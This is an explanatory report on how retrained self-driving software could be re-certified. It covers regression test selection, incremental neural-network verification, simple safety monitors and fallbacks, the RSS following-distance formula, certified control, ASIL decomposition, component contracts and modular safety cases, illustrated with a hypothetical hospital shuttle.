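### Is a retrained model "no worse"?

A claim that the new version is better is strongest when the change can only remove failures. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. The new system then fails only where the old one did, apart from rare design mistakes. Retraining gives no such assurance, because it changes the model's behaviour everywhere.

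Repairing a known defect gives weaker support, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 per cent as a cautious figure for ordinary bug fixes, reasoning that programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Even this looks generous for a retrained driving model, since five of the six updated planners in the ContinualDrive experiments passed fewer scenarios than the originals. A figure of 50 per cent would also not help the shuttle's maker, because the assessor was already 80 per cent confident before she looked at the old record.

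Better methods are another possible justification. If the maker trains version 1.1 on more data and checks it more thoroughly, models built this way may usually be better than models built the old way. But version 1.0 may have been an unusually good product of the old method, so this general claim does not amount to unconditional improvement and does not rule out the odd results above.

The maker could also cite its record of earlier retrainings. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one retraining in twenty makes the vehicle less safe, it would need about 60 earlier retrainings, none of them harmful. At one release a month that takes five years, and someone has to establish that each of the 60 was harmless.

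The most practical evidence is probably a comparison of the two versions on the same tests. Suppose engineers run both through the same 10,000 simulated scenarios, and version 1.1 passes nine that version 1.0 failed but fails three that version 1.0 passed. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this favourable to version 1.1 would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. That is decent evidence of an improvement in the simulator, provided the engineers did not build the set of scenarios around version 1.0's known failures. If they did, nearly any new version would look better.

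The comparison also has to cover the whole route, because version 1.1 may be safer when a child on a scooter appears but, with its longer delay, less safe when anyone else appears. The maker can claim that it is no worse overall only by weighting each effect by how often its situation occurs. An assessor might reasonably ask the maker to remove the delay, or raise the braking threshold to compensate, before discussing any credit for the old record.

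### Choosing which tests to run again

A direct comparison means repeating old tests, and engineers would like to know which to run first and which they can skip. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, the October 2026 study of updates to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, tries using results from before the update to decide. For each of 224 simulated tests, the researchers measured the margin, meaning how far the old software stayed from breaking a requirement, such as cruise control keeping at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead.

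After an update, the researchers run the tests with the smallest margins first. They can also skip tests. Each scenario exists for seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck. If the seven margins differ by less than a chosen threshold, they run only the vehicle with the smallest margin and use its result for the other six.

They tried this on five updates, all of which made the software worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, where finding failures earlier scores higher, running the tests with the smallest margins first scored 0.74 on average, compared with 0.69 for the best existing method and 0.49 for a random order. The existing method found the first failure sooner, after 1.6 tests on average instead of 3. Leaving tests out gave more mixed results. The table shows them for the highest threshold, at which only one vehicle per scenario runs.

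| What the update did | Tests that failed | Time saved | Failing tests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: a tenth of the braking force | 46 of 133 | 4 of 15 hours | 15% |
| Cruise control: half the following distance, gentler braking | 23 of 133 | 4 of 15 hours | 4% |
| Lane keeping: a tenth of the steering | 33 of 91 | 3 of 9.5 hours | 18% |
| Lane keeping: plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 3 of 9.5 hours | 68% |
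| Lane keeping: weaker signal for upcoming bends | 7 of 91 | 3 of 9.5 hours | None |

A lower threshold still saved time on the cruise-control updates without missing any failures, but the researchers found no threshold that did both for lane keeping, where the seven vehicles behaved less alike.

Even after missing 68 per cent of the failing tests, the engineers would still have found eight, enough to stop the release. The bigger risk is an update that causes only two or three failures, all in tests that the engineers skipped. The closest case in the study is the last update, whose seven failures all came from one scenario.

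Engineers could use the old margins to predict the effect of the shuttle's longer delay. Version 1.1 travels 1.7 metres further before it brakes, so it should fail every test at 30 km/h in which version 1.0 stopped less than 1.7 metres short of the person. The margins are a poor guide to what retraining may have done to the recognition of people in wheelchairs, because version 1.0 may have stopped for them with metres to spare. The researchers found the method less effective after disruptive updates. Engineers have to run a retrained model through the whole simulated suite anyway, so the margins only help them find failures there sooner. On a test track, where they can't repeat everything, the margins are a sensible way to choose which tests to repeat.

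### Reusing a proof about a neural network

For some small neural networks, a program called a verifier can prove that the output is acceptable for every input in a given range, or else find an input that produces an unacceptable output. Verifiers that always reach one of these two answers are slow, and until recently they had to start from scratch after even a slight change to the network, as Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*.

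Most of these networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The verifier first approximates the units and calculates a limit on the network's output. If the limit is too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks one unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where that unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. It repeats this until it has settled every case. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of these cases, far too many to try, so the verifier's speed depends on which units it splits.

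IVAN, the tool Ugare and colleagues built, stores the splits that worked for the old network and starts from them when it checks the new one. It also drops splits that helped little. In their small illustrative network, a proof from scratch takes nine checks, reusing the old splits takes five, and dropping the unhelpful ones cuts that to three. IVAN still checks every case with the new weights, so the result is a full proof about the new network and does not assume the update was harmless.

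IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again on a set of image classifiers. On a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, it was 3.8 times as fast, and 43 times as fast in the best case. These networks are tiny compared with those used for driving. The aircraft networks have 300 units each and take five numbers as input, and the image classifiers take images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. A high-definition camera frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels. IVAN also requires the new network to have the same structure as the old one, so it cannot be used for an update that adds layers.

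*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a more direct kind of reuse. Engineers prove the requirement once for a whole range of weights, and the proof still holds if the retrained weights stay inside that range. A wider range allows bigger updates but loosens the calculated limits, and if the range is too wide, the proof fails. If retraining changes only the last layer, the verifier can reuse its results for all the earlier ones. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that its method, DeepInc, usually outperforms verifying from scratch as long as the weights have not changed much.

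A manufacturer may also keep the same network but need to prove something different about it, for example when the shuttle's speed limit rises from 30 to 50 km/h. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers this case by recording combinations of unit states that cannot occur together and reusing them in later proofs about the same network where they provably still apply.

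For the shuttle, these methods would suit a small network that decides whether to brake based on distance and speed, because engineers can write down the requirement and the full range of inputs. They are much less useful for perception. A typical proof about an image classifier shows that it gives the right answer for one photograph and every slightly brighter or darker version of it. Nobody can define the full set of images that contain a child, so there is no general proof about recognising children that engineers could reuse after an update.

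## Can a simple monitor limit what has to be re-certified?

Engineers can redo a proof with little effort after an update only if the module is small and has a written specification. Designers can therefore give the safety-critical decision to a small module and leave the rest of the driving to complex software, a design known as the monitor/actuator pattern. In the shuttle, the complex software would plan the path and speed, and a separate monitor would check each plan against a few fixed rules and brake if the plan broke one. Koopman and Wagner recommended this pattern for driverless vehicles in a 2016 paper.

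*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller is complex, and a second controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. In a general version called Simplex, designers work out the states from which the simple controller can still recover, and the system switches to the simple controller at the edge of that region. For the shuttle, the edge is the 20-metre stopping distance, so a monitor that waits until a person is 15 metres away can only make the collision less severe.

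### How the complex part gets a lower grade

ISO 26262 allows designers to split one safety requirement between two redundant parts, which can then have lower ASILs. This is called ASIL decomposition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) lists the permitted splits. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus ordinary quality management.

The last split suits a monitor. Suppose the shuttle has an ASIL D requirement to brake for any person within 20 metres. The monitor must meet that requirement at ASIL D, and the driving software needs only ordinary quality management. The driving software's developers no longer have to apply the strictest software methods, many of which do not suit trained models.

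Under the standard, each part must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. If the monitor and the driving software share a computer, a crash could disable both, so both keep the original grade, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped to develop the standard, reports that some companies applied the method in ways that did not fully match its intent. One likely reason is that designers build systems from components that already carry a grade. Two ASIL B components make an ASIL D system only if they meet both conditions.

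The first condition is hard to meet when sensors are involved. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system. In its main example, radar, camera and lidar channels vote on emergency braking. Each channel occasionally misses an object, so none meets the requirement by itself. BMW therefore had to develop each channel at the original grade, even though the vote would hide most software faults in a single channel. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could accept a numerical analysis of how software faults and sensor errors interact. ISO registered a revision of the relevant part of the standard in October 2024.

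### What could stay fixed

Version 1.1 takes a fifth of a second longer to recognise people, which invalidated the claim that the shuttle stops for anyone on the crossing. If the shuttle had a monitor with its own lidar and computer and a direct connection to the brakes, this delay would not affect the monitor. The monitor's tests, the braking trials and the part of the safety case that links them would therefore still apply.

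The manufacturer could then update the driving software every month without reopening that claim. It would still have to rerun its simulated scenarios to check that the shuttle obeys traffic lights and does not block the road. But the slowest evidence to collect, about rare and severe collisions, would mostly concern a part that had not changed.

### A following distance with a proof

The monitor's rules make up a safety envelope, an explicit set of conditions the vehicle must stay within. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a safety argument that, unlike road testing, would not have to be redone whenever a line of planning code changes.

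RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot prevent others from hitting it. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

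The first rule requires a minimum gap. The worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only as hard as it is guaranteed to. The gap has to cover the difference between their stopping distances:

gap = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2·b) − w² / (2·c)

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the reaction time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its guaranteed minimum braking and c is the front car's maximum braking. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

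| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during its reaction time | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Rear car while braking from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Front car while braking from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25 m |
| Required gap | 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 | 40.4 m |

Whenever the gap falls below 40.4 metres, the rear car has half a second to react and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof assumes that the car starts with a safe gap and shows that each time the gap becomes too short, the required response prevents a collision and either restores the gap or stops the car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this car-following rule with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, and derives monitors from the proof to check simulated cars.

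The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. Changing one at a time gives very different gaps.

| Changed assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Reaction takes 0.7 seconds | 46.7 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 2 m/s², for example on a slippery road | 95.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because cautious values extend the proof to more situations but make the car drive so defensively that it holds up traffic.

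Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, checked the formula in a project funded by Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. They found that it compares only where the cars come to rest, so it can miss an earlier collision when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is behind a truck at 20 m/s. The truck brakes at 4 m/s², and the car holds its speed for half a second before braking at 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum safe gap of 21.3 metres, but the car gains 23.5 metres on the truck before their speeds match. A car that starts 22 metres behind therefore hits the truck, even though the formula counts that gap as safe. Koopman and colleagues added a term that covers this case.

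They also calculated gaps for cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in a wide range of conditions, which ran from 1.4 metres to 727 metres. The largest was for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. Always using that gap would make the car useless, so Koopman and colleagues divide the ODD into small regions, such as dry flat road or icy hill, and prove a following distance for each. Each proof holds as long as the vehicle has correctly identified its region, but whether it has done so remains uncertain.

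### When stopping is dangerous too

A monitor that can only brake relies on a stopped vehicle being safe. ISO 26262 relies on much the same tacit assumption, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). But a shuttle that stops across the hospital's ambulance entrance creates a new danger, and real driverless fleets have blocked streets by stopping in them.

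Designers therefore add a third part, a fallback that can bring the vehicle to a safe place. In Mobileye's version, called Primary, Guardian, Fallback, the primary system plans a path, the guardian checks it, and the vehicle switches to the fallback's path if the guardian rejects the primary's. Mobileye argues that a majority vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but not when one system proposes turning left, another turning right and a third going straight.

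Because the fallback's trips are short, engineers can test them thoroughly. If it drives for no more than a minute, at no more than 15 km/h, it covers at most 250 metres. On the shuttle's four-kilometre route, engineers could choose a stopping place every 200 metres and test all 40 approaches, 20 in each direction.

Engineers also have to show that the fallback survives the fault that triggers it. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) uses model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a model, to see how a driving system responds to each fault alone and each pair of faults. ISO 26262 generally treats combinations of three or more faults as safe, and leaving them out keeps the search manageable, since a system with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs of faulty parts but 1,140 groups of three.

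### Where the monitor gets its information

The monitor must know the gap to apply the RSS formula, and perception, which measures the gap, is usually the most complex part of the vehicle. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions, but that an ordinary design cannot do all three.

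Their example is lidar in snow. A monitor that ignores close reflections when they make up less than a tenth of the total can drive through snowflakes, but it will also miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. A stricter monitor brakes for the snow. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles solves the problem but is much harder to verify. RSS has the same difficulty because in practice it relies on the car's full perception software.

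Jackson and colleagues, at MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and a Brazilian university, therefore propose "certified control", in which the driving software has to prove to the monitor that each action is safe. The software submits a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings that support it. This certificate is separate from the authority's safety certificate and is valid only for a moment. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the software can select readings but cannot forge them.

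For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of lidar points. Each point shows that nothing blocked the laser between the sensor and the spot that reflected it. The monitor checks that no point is closer than the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. The driving software may use any method to discard reflections from snowflakes. If it wrongly discards the reflections from a fallen branch, it leaves too large a gap between the points and the monitor rejects the certificate.

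Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale racecar. With confetti falling as snow, the monitor accepted the certificate when the way was clear. They then deliberately introduced a fault that made the filter discard plastic cables representing branches, and the monitor blocked the car. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. They proved by hand that the monitor's code is correct, and used an automated solver to show that its checks rule out obstacles above a certain size. The proofs do not depend on how the driving software filters the data, so they still hold after any update to the filter.

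They do depend on the permitted size of the gaps. In an earlier paper on the project, also titled *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues chose a setting that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres. At motorway distances it can rule out a car in the way but not a motorcycle. At the shuttle's 20 metres, the same setting rules out obstacles at least 19 centimetres wide, which is narrower than a small child's shoulders. The vertical gaps are larger, so a car park barrier can fall between two scan lines.

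The lidar check also depends on knowing where the lane is, which requires a camera. Chow and colleagues built a second monitor that checks whether the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed image. They replayed recorded drives in simulation with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and the monitor caught several wrong lane lines. It also rejected certificates when paint had faded or queueing cars hid the lines. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for production. On the racecar, the monitor rejected false lines made of coloured tape. In a further test that combined camera and lidar, it rejected a false lane line on a raised platform.

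These small demonstrations do not show how often a full-size vehicle would stop unnecessarily. A certificate also needs driving software that can identify the evidence it relies on, which rules out most end-to-end networks.

### False alarms and shared faults

Even if each check is very unlikely to produce a false alarm, a monitor that checks many times a second can cause frequent unnecessary stops. The shuttle runs 16 hours a day, so a monitor that checks ten times a second makes 576,000 checks. If one in a million of them produces a false alarm, the shuttle makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every other day, perhaps with passengers standing. Requiring two alarms in a row would eliminate most of these stops, but it would delay necessary ones by a tenth of a second, in which the shuttle travels 0.8 metres at 30 km/h.

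Werling and colleagues' worked example shows the same trade-off. Each sensor channel requests emergency braking only after several readings, and this delay is the main cause of late braking. Removing the delay would have caused more false braking, and lowering the top speed would have made the feature much less useful, so the engineers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. *The Safety Shell* (2023) concludes from a survey that existing ways of handling such problems on the road cannot make vehicles much safer without seriously reducing how often they can drive themselves. It proposes choosing between several driving channels, so that rejecting one does not end the journey. In its numerical case studies, this approach was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept the vehicle driving itself more of the time.

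Voting reduces false alarms and missed obstacles, because a single channel can neither trigger the brakes nor prevent braking. It also reduces the testing needed. In another example, Werling and colleagues suppose that three sensors meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 91,000. Engineers who tested only the system as a whole would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. Mobileye makes a similar claim for its three-part design. If each part fails independently with probability ε, the combined system fails with a probability of the order of ε². If each part fails once in 1,000 times, the combined system fails about three times in a million.

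However, it is hard to establish that sensors fail independently. Radar and lidar both sometimes have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background. If a shared cause makes two of the three sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the system fails about once in 9,000, ten times as often as calculated. There is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 test encounters would not reveal the shared cause.

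BMW responds by using different types of sensor and training each channel's neural network on separate data. It also looks for conditions, such as a particular kind of target, that affect several channels at once, and includes them in the risk calculation. These measures reduce the problem, but Werling and colleagues say that shared influences often cannot be eliminated.

### Hazards nobody wrote down

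A monitor enforces only the rules it contains. If a shuttle's monitor has one rule, to keep the stopping distance clear, it can't protect a child on a scooter who suddenly enters the lane five metres ahead. The lane is clear until she appears, and by then the monitor brakes too late.

A rule that limits speed where the view is blocked would help. With one second of delay and braking at 3 m/s², the shuttle can stop within five metres from about 12 km/h, so the monitor could enforce that speed past parked vans near the school. Enforcing it beside every parked car would make the service very slow. Koopman and colleagues suggest matching the level of caution to the evidence, with little at night, more when children are nearby, and most when a ball rolls into the street. But the software that detects these conditions would then be safety-critical, and it might include a trained model.

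No list of rules will cover every hazard. Koopman and colleagues mention a boulder that stops the car in front more abruptly than its brakes could, a lorry that spills its load of slime eels, and a car that slides backwards down an icy hill. Each breaks an assumption used to calculate the following distance. Engineers can monitor vehicles in service and add rules as new hazards appear, but every new rule changes the monitor, which was supposed to stay fixed.

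### Updates that still reopen the certificate

| Update to the shuttle | Does the monitor's evidence still hold? | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New planner | Yes | How often the monitor has to intervene; traffic rules |
| Retrained perception in the driving software | Yes, if the monitor does not use it | The same |
| Retrained network inside the monitor | No | Detection in every relevant scenario |
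| New lidar, or the same one in a new position | No | Gaps between points; detection |
| Different tyres or brakes | Partly | Braking distance |
| Higher speed or a second route | Partly | The envelope's numbers, and possibly new rules |
| New monitor rule | No | The monitor and its false alarms |

A new planner needs to be checked for how often it relies on the monitor, because the monitor will sometimes fail too. Suppose the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 91,000. If version 1.0 of the planner needs the monitor once every 1,000 hours, the monitor will miss a dangerous situation once every 91 million hours on average. If version 1.1 drives closer to parked cars and needs the monitor every ten hours, the same monitor will miss one every 910,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

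BMW avoids part of this problem by not counting on the ordinary driving software to avoid collisions. It calculates how often a dangerous situation arises and requires the safety channels to be good enough by themselves. An improved planner then cannot weaken the calculation unless it creates new kinds of dangerous situations. To check a retrained safety channel, BMW runs each new software version on the raw sensor data and true object positions saved from its track tests. Engineers don't have to repeat those tests unless the sensors change.

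*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes earlier work on a more flexible approach, in which the vehicle assesses whether redundant parts are independent and configures its monitoring and voting to match. This could make it easier to add a new component, but the assessment software would itself need strong evidence.

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer would still have to assess and record each update. The monitor gives the manufacturer a better argument that an update leaves the approval unaffected, but the authority can examine that argument. The argument would be easier to check if the safety case treated the monitor as a separate component with its own evidence.

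### What current vehicles use

Designers have largely settled on a main driving system, a checker and a fallback. *Safetronic 2024*, a conference preview from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, reports that an industry working group found this combination the most suitable for its reference case of highly automated driving. The combination helps keep the vehicle available and makes it easier to split ASILs, but the group saw keeping the parts independent as a key challenge.

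BMW's approved system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, works much like this. Its main channel combines all the sensors and aims for a comfortable ride. If the vehicle violates the safety limits calculated from two or more individual sensors, it switches to a fallback path. The safety checks are simple, but in Werling and colleagues' example, the object tracking that feeds them uses neural networks. BMW can therefore change how the car drives more easily than it can change how the safety channels detect obstacles. A team works around the clock to review every emergency stopping manoeuvre in the customer fleet, and BMW has set criteria for switching the system off in an area where incidents cluster.

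Mobileye's investor presentation shows its three-part design with RSS as a separate layer, though this is the company's own account and not a test result. Many ordinary cars have a more limited monitor, automatic emergency braking. Jackson and colleagues note that it may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it is useful but cannot guarantee safety.

The shuttle's fallback would have to do more than the one in BMW's car, because the shuttle has no driver to take over in heavy rain or after a component failure.

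## Can a vehicle be certified in parts?

A monitor separates one small module from the rest of the vehicle. Engineers can extend this separation to every part, so that each has its own evidence and the maker can replace one without reassessing all the others. A conventional car's approval already draws on separate approvals for its brakes, lights and other systems. The shuttle's ADS, however, has a single approval that covers its sensors, computers and software.

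### Contracts between parts

Certifying a vehicle by component relies on assume-guarantee contracts. The developer of each part specifies what the part needs from its surroundings (the assumptions) and what it delivers if those needs are met (the guarantees). If a replacement part needs no more than the original and delivers at least as much, the rest of the safety argument still holds, even if the new part works differently inside.

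*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) explains contracts using the example of a car that brakes automatically behind another vehicle. Perception, control and the brakes each have their own contract. For the shuttle, the three contracts might look like this.

| Part | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Clean sensors, no snow | Distance to the nearest person ahead, accurate to 5 cm and at most 0.5 seconds old |
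| Braking module | A distance of that accuracy and age | A "brake" signal within 0.1 seconds if the distance is 20 metres or less |
| Brakes | A speed of at most 30 km/h, no ice | Braking starts within 0.4 seconds and slows the shuttle by 3 metres per second every second |

The delays add up to one second, so the shuttle needs 19.91 metres to stop. It brakes when the measured distance is 20 metres, which leaves 9 centimetres for measurement error, and the perception error is at most 5 centimetres. The three contracts together therefore imply that the shuttle stops in time, though a real design would leave a larger margin.

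Contracts also let engineers use different kinds of evidence for different conditions. The car in the example has a radar guaranteed by its maker if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, a laser sensor guaranteed by its maker in air free of rain and snow, and a learned camera system with no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three readings, so if the radar reads 19.9 metres and the laser 20.1, the result lies between them whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove the perception contract for wide vehicles in clear air and concentrate their simulations on the remaining conditions. For the same computing time, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole car as one unit. After a change, engineers would have to verify only the parts that had changed. However, the car was a simplified model, and the proof depends on the sensor makers' figures being correct.

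### Parts for a vehicle that nobody has designed yet

A lidar supplier sells to many carmakers and cannot know every vehicle that will use its product. ISO 26262 therefore allows a "safety element out of context", a part that the supplier develops under the standard for an assumed vehicle. When the carmaker installs the part, it must confirm that the assumptions hold. If they do not, it must start an impact analysis, as *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) explains. According to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), the supplier must also verify every possible configuration or justify leaving some out. A lidar with four scan rates, three range modes and five filter settings has 60 possible configurations.

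ISO 21448 has an equivalent for hazards that arise without a fault. The supplier documents the part's weaknesses, the conditions that trigger them and how often those conditions may occur. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies this to a path planner intended for three driving functions. The carmaker still has to check the planner's assumptions for each function in the whole vehicle.

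Separate evidence for each part is of little use if the parts can disturb one another. *Certify the Uncertified* examines Jailhouse, software that divides one computer into isolated sections so that critical and non-critical programs can share it. The paper treats this isolation as a starting point and describes Jailhouse as far from certification as a safety element.

### Guarantees for parts that learn

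Nobody can guarantee that a trained detector will find every person, so its contract has to contain probabilities. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and gives the detector a separate guarantee for each one.

Suppose the shuttle's detector has found 6 of 10 people in wet, dark conditions and 980 of 1,000 in all others. The pooled detection rate is 97.6 per cent. The method of Herd and colleagues adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation, which gives estimates of 58 per cent for wet darkness and 97.9 per cent elsewhere. It also gives these estimates uncertainties of 17 per cent and 0.2 per cent respectively. If 5 per cent of the driving takes place in wet darkness, the overall estimate is 95.9 per cent. When the estimated probability of rain is 70 per cent, a new observation counts as 0.7 of an observation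 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues tried this on an object detector trained on a public driving dataset, and it exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden. Certifying a vehicle in parts would require combining the contracts of several components, which they have not yet done.

### Certificates with conditions attached

In *WAP*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) propose conditional safety certificates, which the machines themselves evaluate during operation. Safety experts or an authorised body issue each certificate after checking the argument behind it. The certificate lists several possible guarantees and the demands that other components must meet for each one to hold. Some guarantees also depend on run-time evidence, such as a temperature reading. When components connect, their software works out which guarantees currently hold.

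In farming, for example, an attached implement can control a tractor's speed and steering. Different manufacturers make the tractors, implements and positioning systems, so nobody can analyse every combination in advance.

A conditional certificate for the shuttle's lidar might guarantee detection at 20 metres in dry weather but only at 12 metres in heavy rain. With a one-second delay, the shuttle can stop within 12 metres when travelling at 6 metres per second (21.6 km/h). It could lower its speed limit to that speed in heavy rain without new approval, because the authority would already have assessed both cases. Schneider and colleagues call their certificates a first step that is not yet mature enough.

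### Replacing the shuttle's lidar

A modular safety case divides the argument into modules, one for each part of the vehicle, such as the brakes, the planner or the lidar. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which claims branch into narrower claims until each branch ends in evidence.

Suppose the supplier stops making the shuttle's lidar. The replacement fits the same bracket and sends the same messages, but it measures distance to within 15 centimetres instead of 5. Change impact analysis traces the effects of this change through the safety case. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) label each claim "reuse" if it still holds, "recheck" if it is not yet known whether it holds, and "revise" if it no longer holds.

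| Claim in the shuttle's safety case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the shuttle by 3 metres per second every second | Reuse | The brakes have not changed |
| The planner responds safely to cars at known positions | Reuse | These simulations bypass the sensors |
| The lidar detects a child at 20 metres | Recheck | The supplier's tests may not match the conditions on this shuttle |
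| No single cause disables both lidar and radar | Recheck | The new lidar may share a weakness with the radar |
| Braking at a measured 20 metres is early enough | Revise | The measurement error is now larger |
| The training data match the shuttle's sensors | Revise | The data came from the old lidar |
| The simulator reproduces the shuttle's sensors | Revise | It models the old lidar |

The claim about braking at 20 metres fails by 6 centimetres. With an error of 15 centimetres, a person measured at 20 metres may be only 19.85 metres away, and the shuttle needs 19.91 metres to stop. Raising the threshold to 20.1 metres solves the problem.

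A broad claim gets the worst label among the claims that support it, so "The shuttle stops for people on the crossing" gets the label "revise" even though the brakes are unaffected. The maker doesn't have to repeat the braking trials or the planner's simulations, but it does have to collect new perception data, which is the expensive part.

The labels on existing claims do not show whether a new claim is needed. If the new lidar restarts after a dip in its power supply, it may detect nothing for two seconds, while the shuttle travels 16.7 metres. The old lidar never did this, so the safety case has no claim about it. The engineers have to repeat the hazard analysis for the lidar and add a claim, for example that the shuttle brakes as soon as the lidar stops sending data.

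Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) warn in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that people who gather evidence before planning the safety argument tend to fit the argument to whatever evidence they have, a bias that has contributed to serious incidents in fields such as aviation. The shuttle's engineers should therefore decide what they must show about the new lidar before they read the supplier's test reports.

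The authority still has to decide whether to extend the approval or require a new one, but if it has a list of claims with reasons, it can dispute specific ones.

### Automating the analysis

Safety engineers mostly do this work by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found the upkeep of safety cases costly and error-prone. The survey also found impact analyses too pessimistic, meaning they reopen more of the safety case than necessary.

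Murphy and colleagues automate the labelling for product lines, families of products that share most of their design but differ in optional features. Thirty yes-or-no options can produce more than a billion versions, far too many for separate safety cases. Their software keeps one safety case and marks which versions each claim applies to. A fleet in which some shuttles have the old lidar and others have the new one is a small product line. The maker could release an update immediately to the shuttles whose evidence still holds.

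One test of this approach used a model of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs, in 20 versions. The researchers then added a screen showing past infusions to every version with a display, and a new option for programming the infusion rate brought the total to 25 versions. The proof that a pump stops delivering the drug after an alarm remained valid for versions without a display. Existing versions with a display needed a recheck, and the new versions had no evidence yet. The software could not test whether the history screen affected the alarms, so it flagged every version with that screen.

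Murphy and colleagues proved that their labels are correct for arguments built from formal templates. A handwritten argument gets the label "recheck", and so does everything beneath it. Most safety cases are handwritten, so a carmaker would have to restructure its own before the software saved much work.

Abeywickrama and colleagues link the safety argument directly to a formal model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The model includes rules such as requiring the robot to slow down when radiation reaches a warning level. Each time an engineer saves a change to the list of properties to verify, a plugin reruns the checks and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case. The plugin covers only the design stage, and engineers still add the labels for later monitoring by hand. If the shuttle's maker used such a tool, someone would first have to describe the new lidar correctly in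 the model.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the University of Warwick and the company Wayve, is the work closest to a commercial self-driving system. It applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, in which Wayve uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. The method adds explicit counterarguments, known as defeaters, which developers have to answer or accept as remaining risk.

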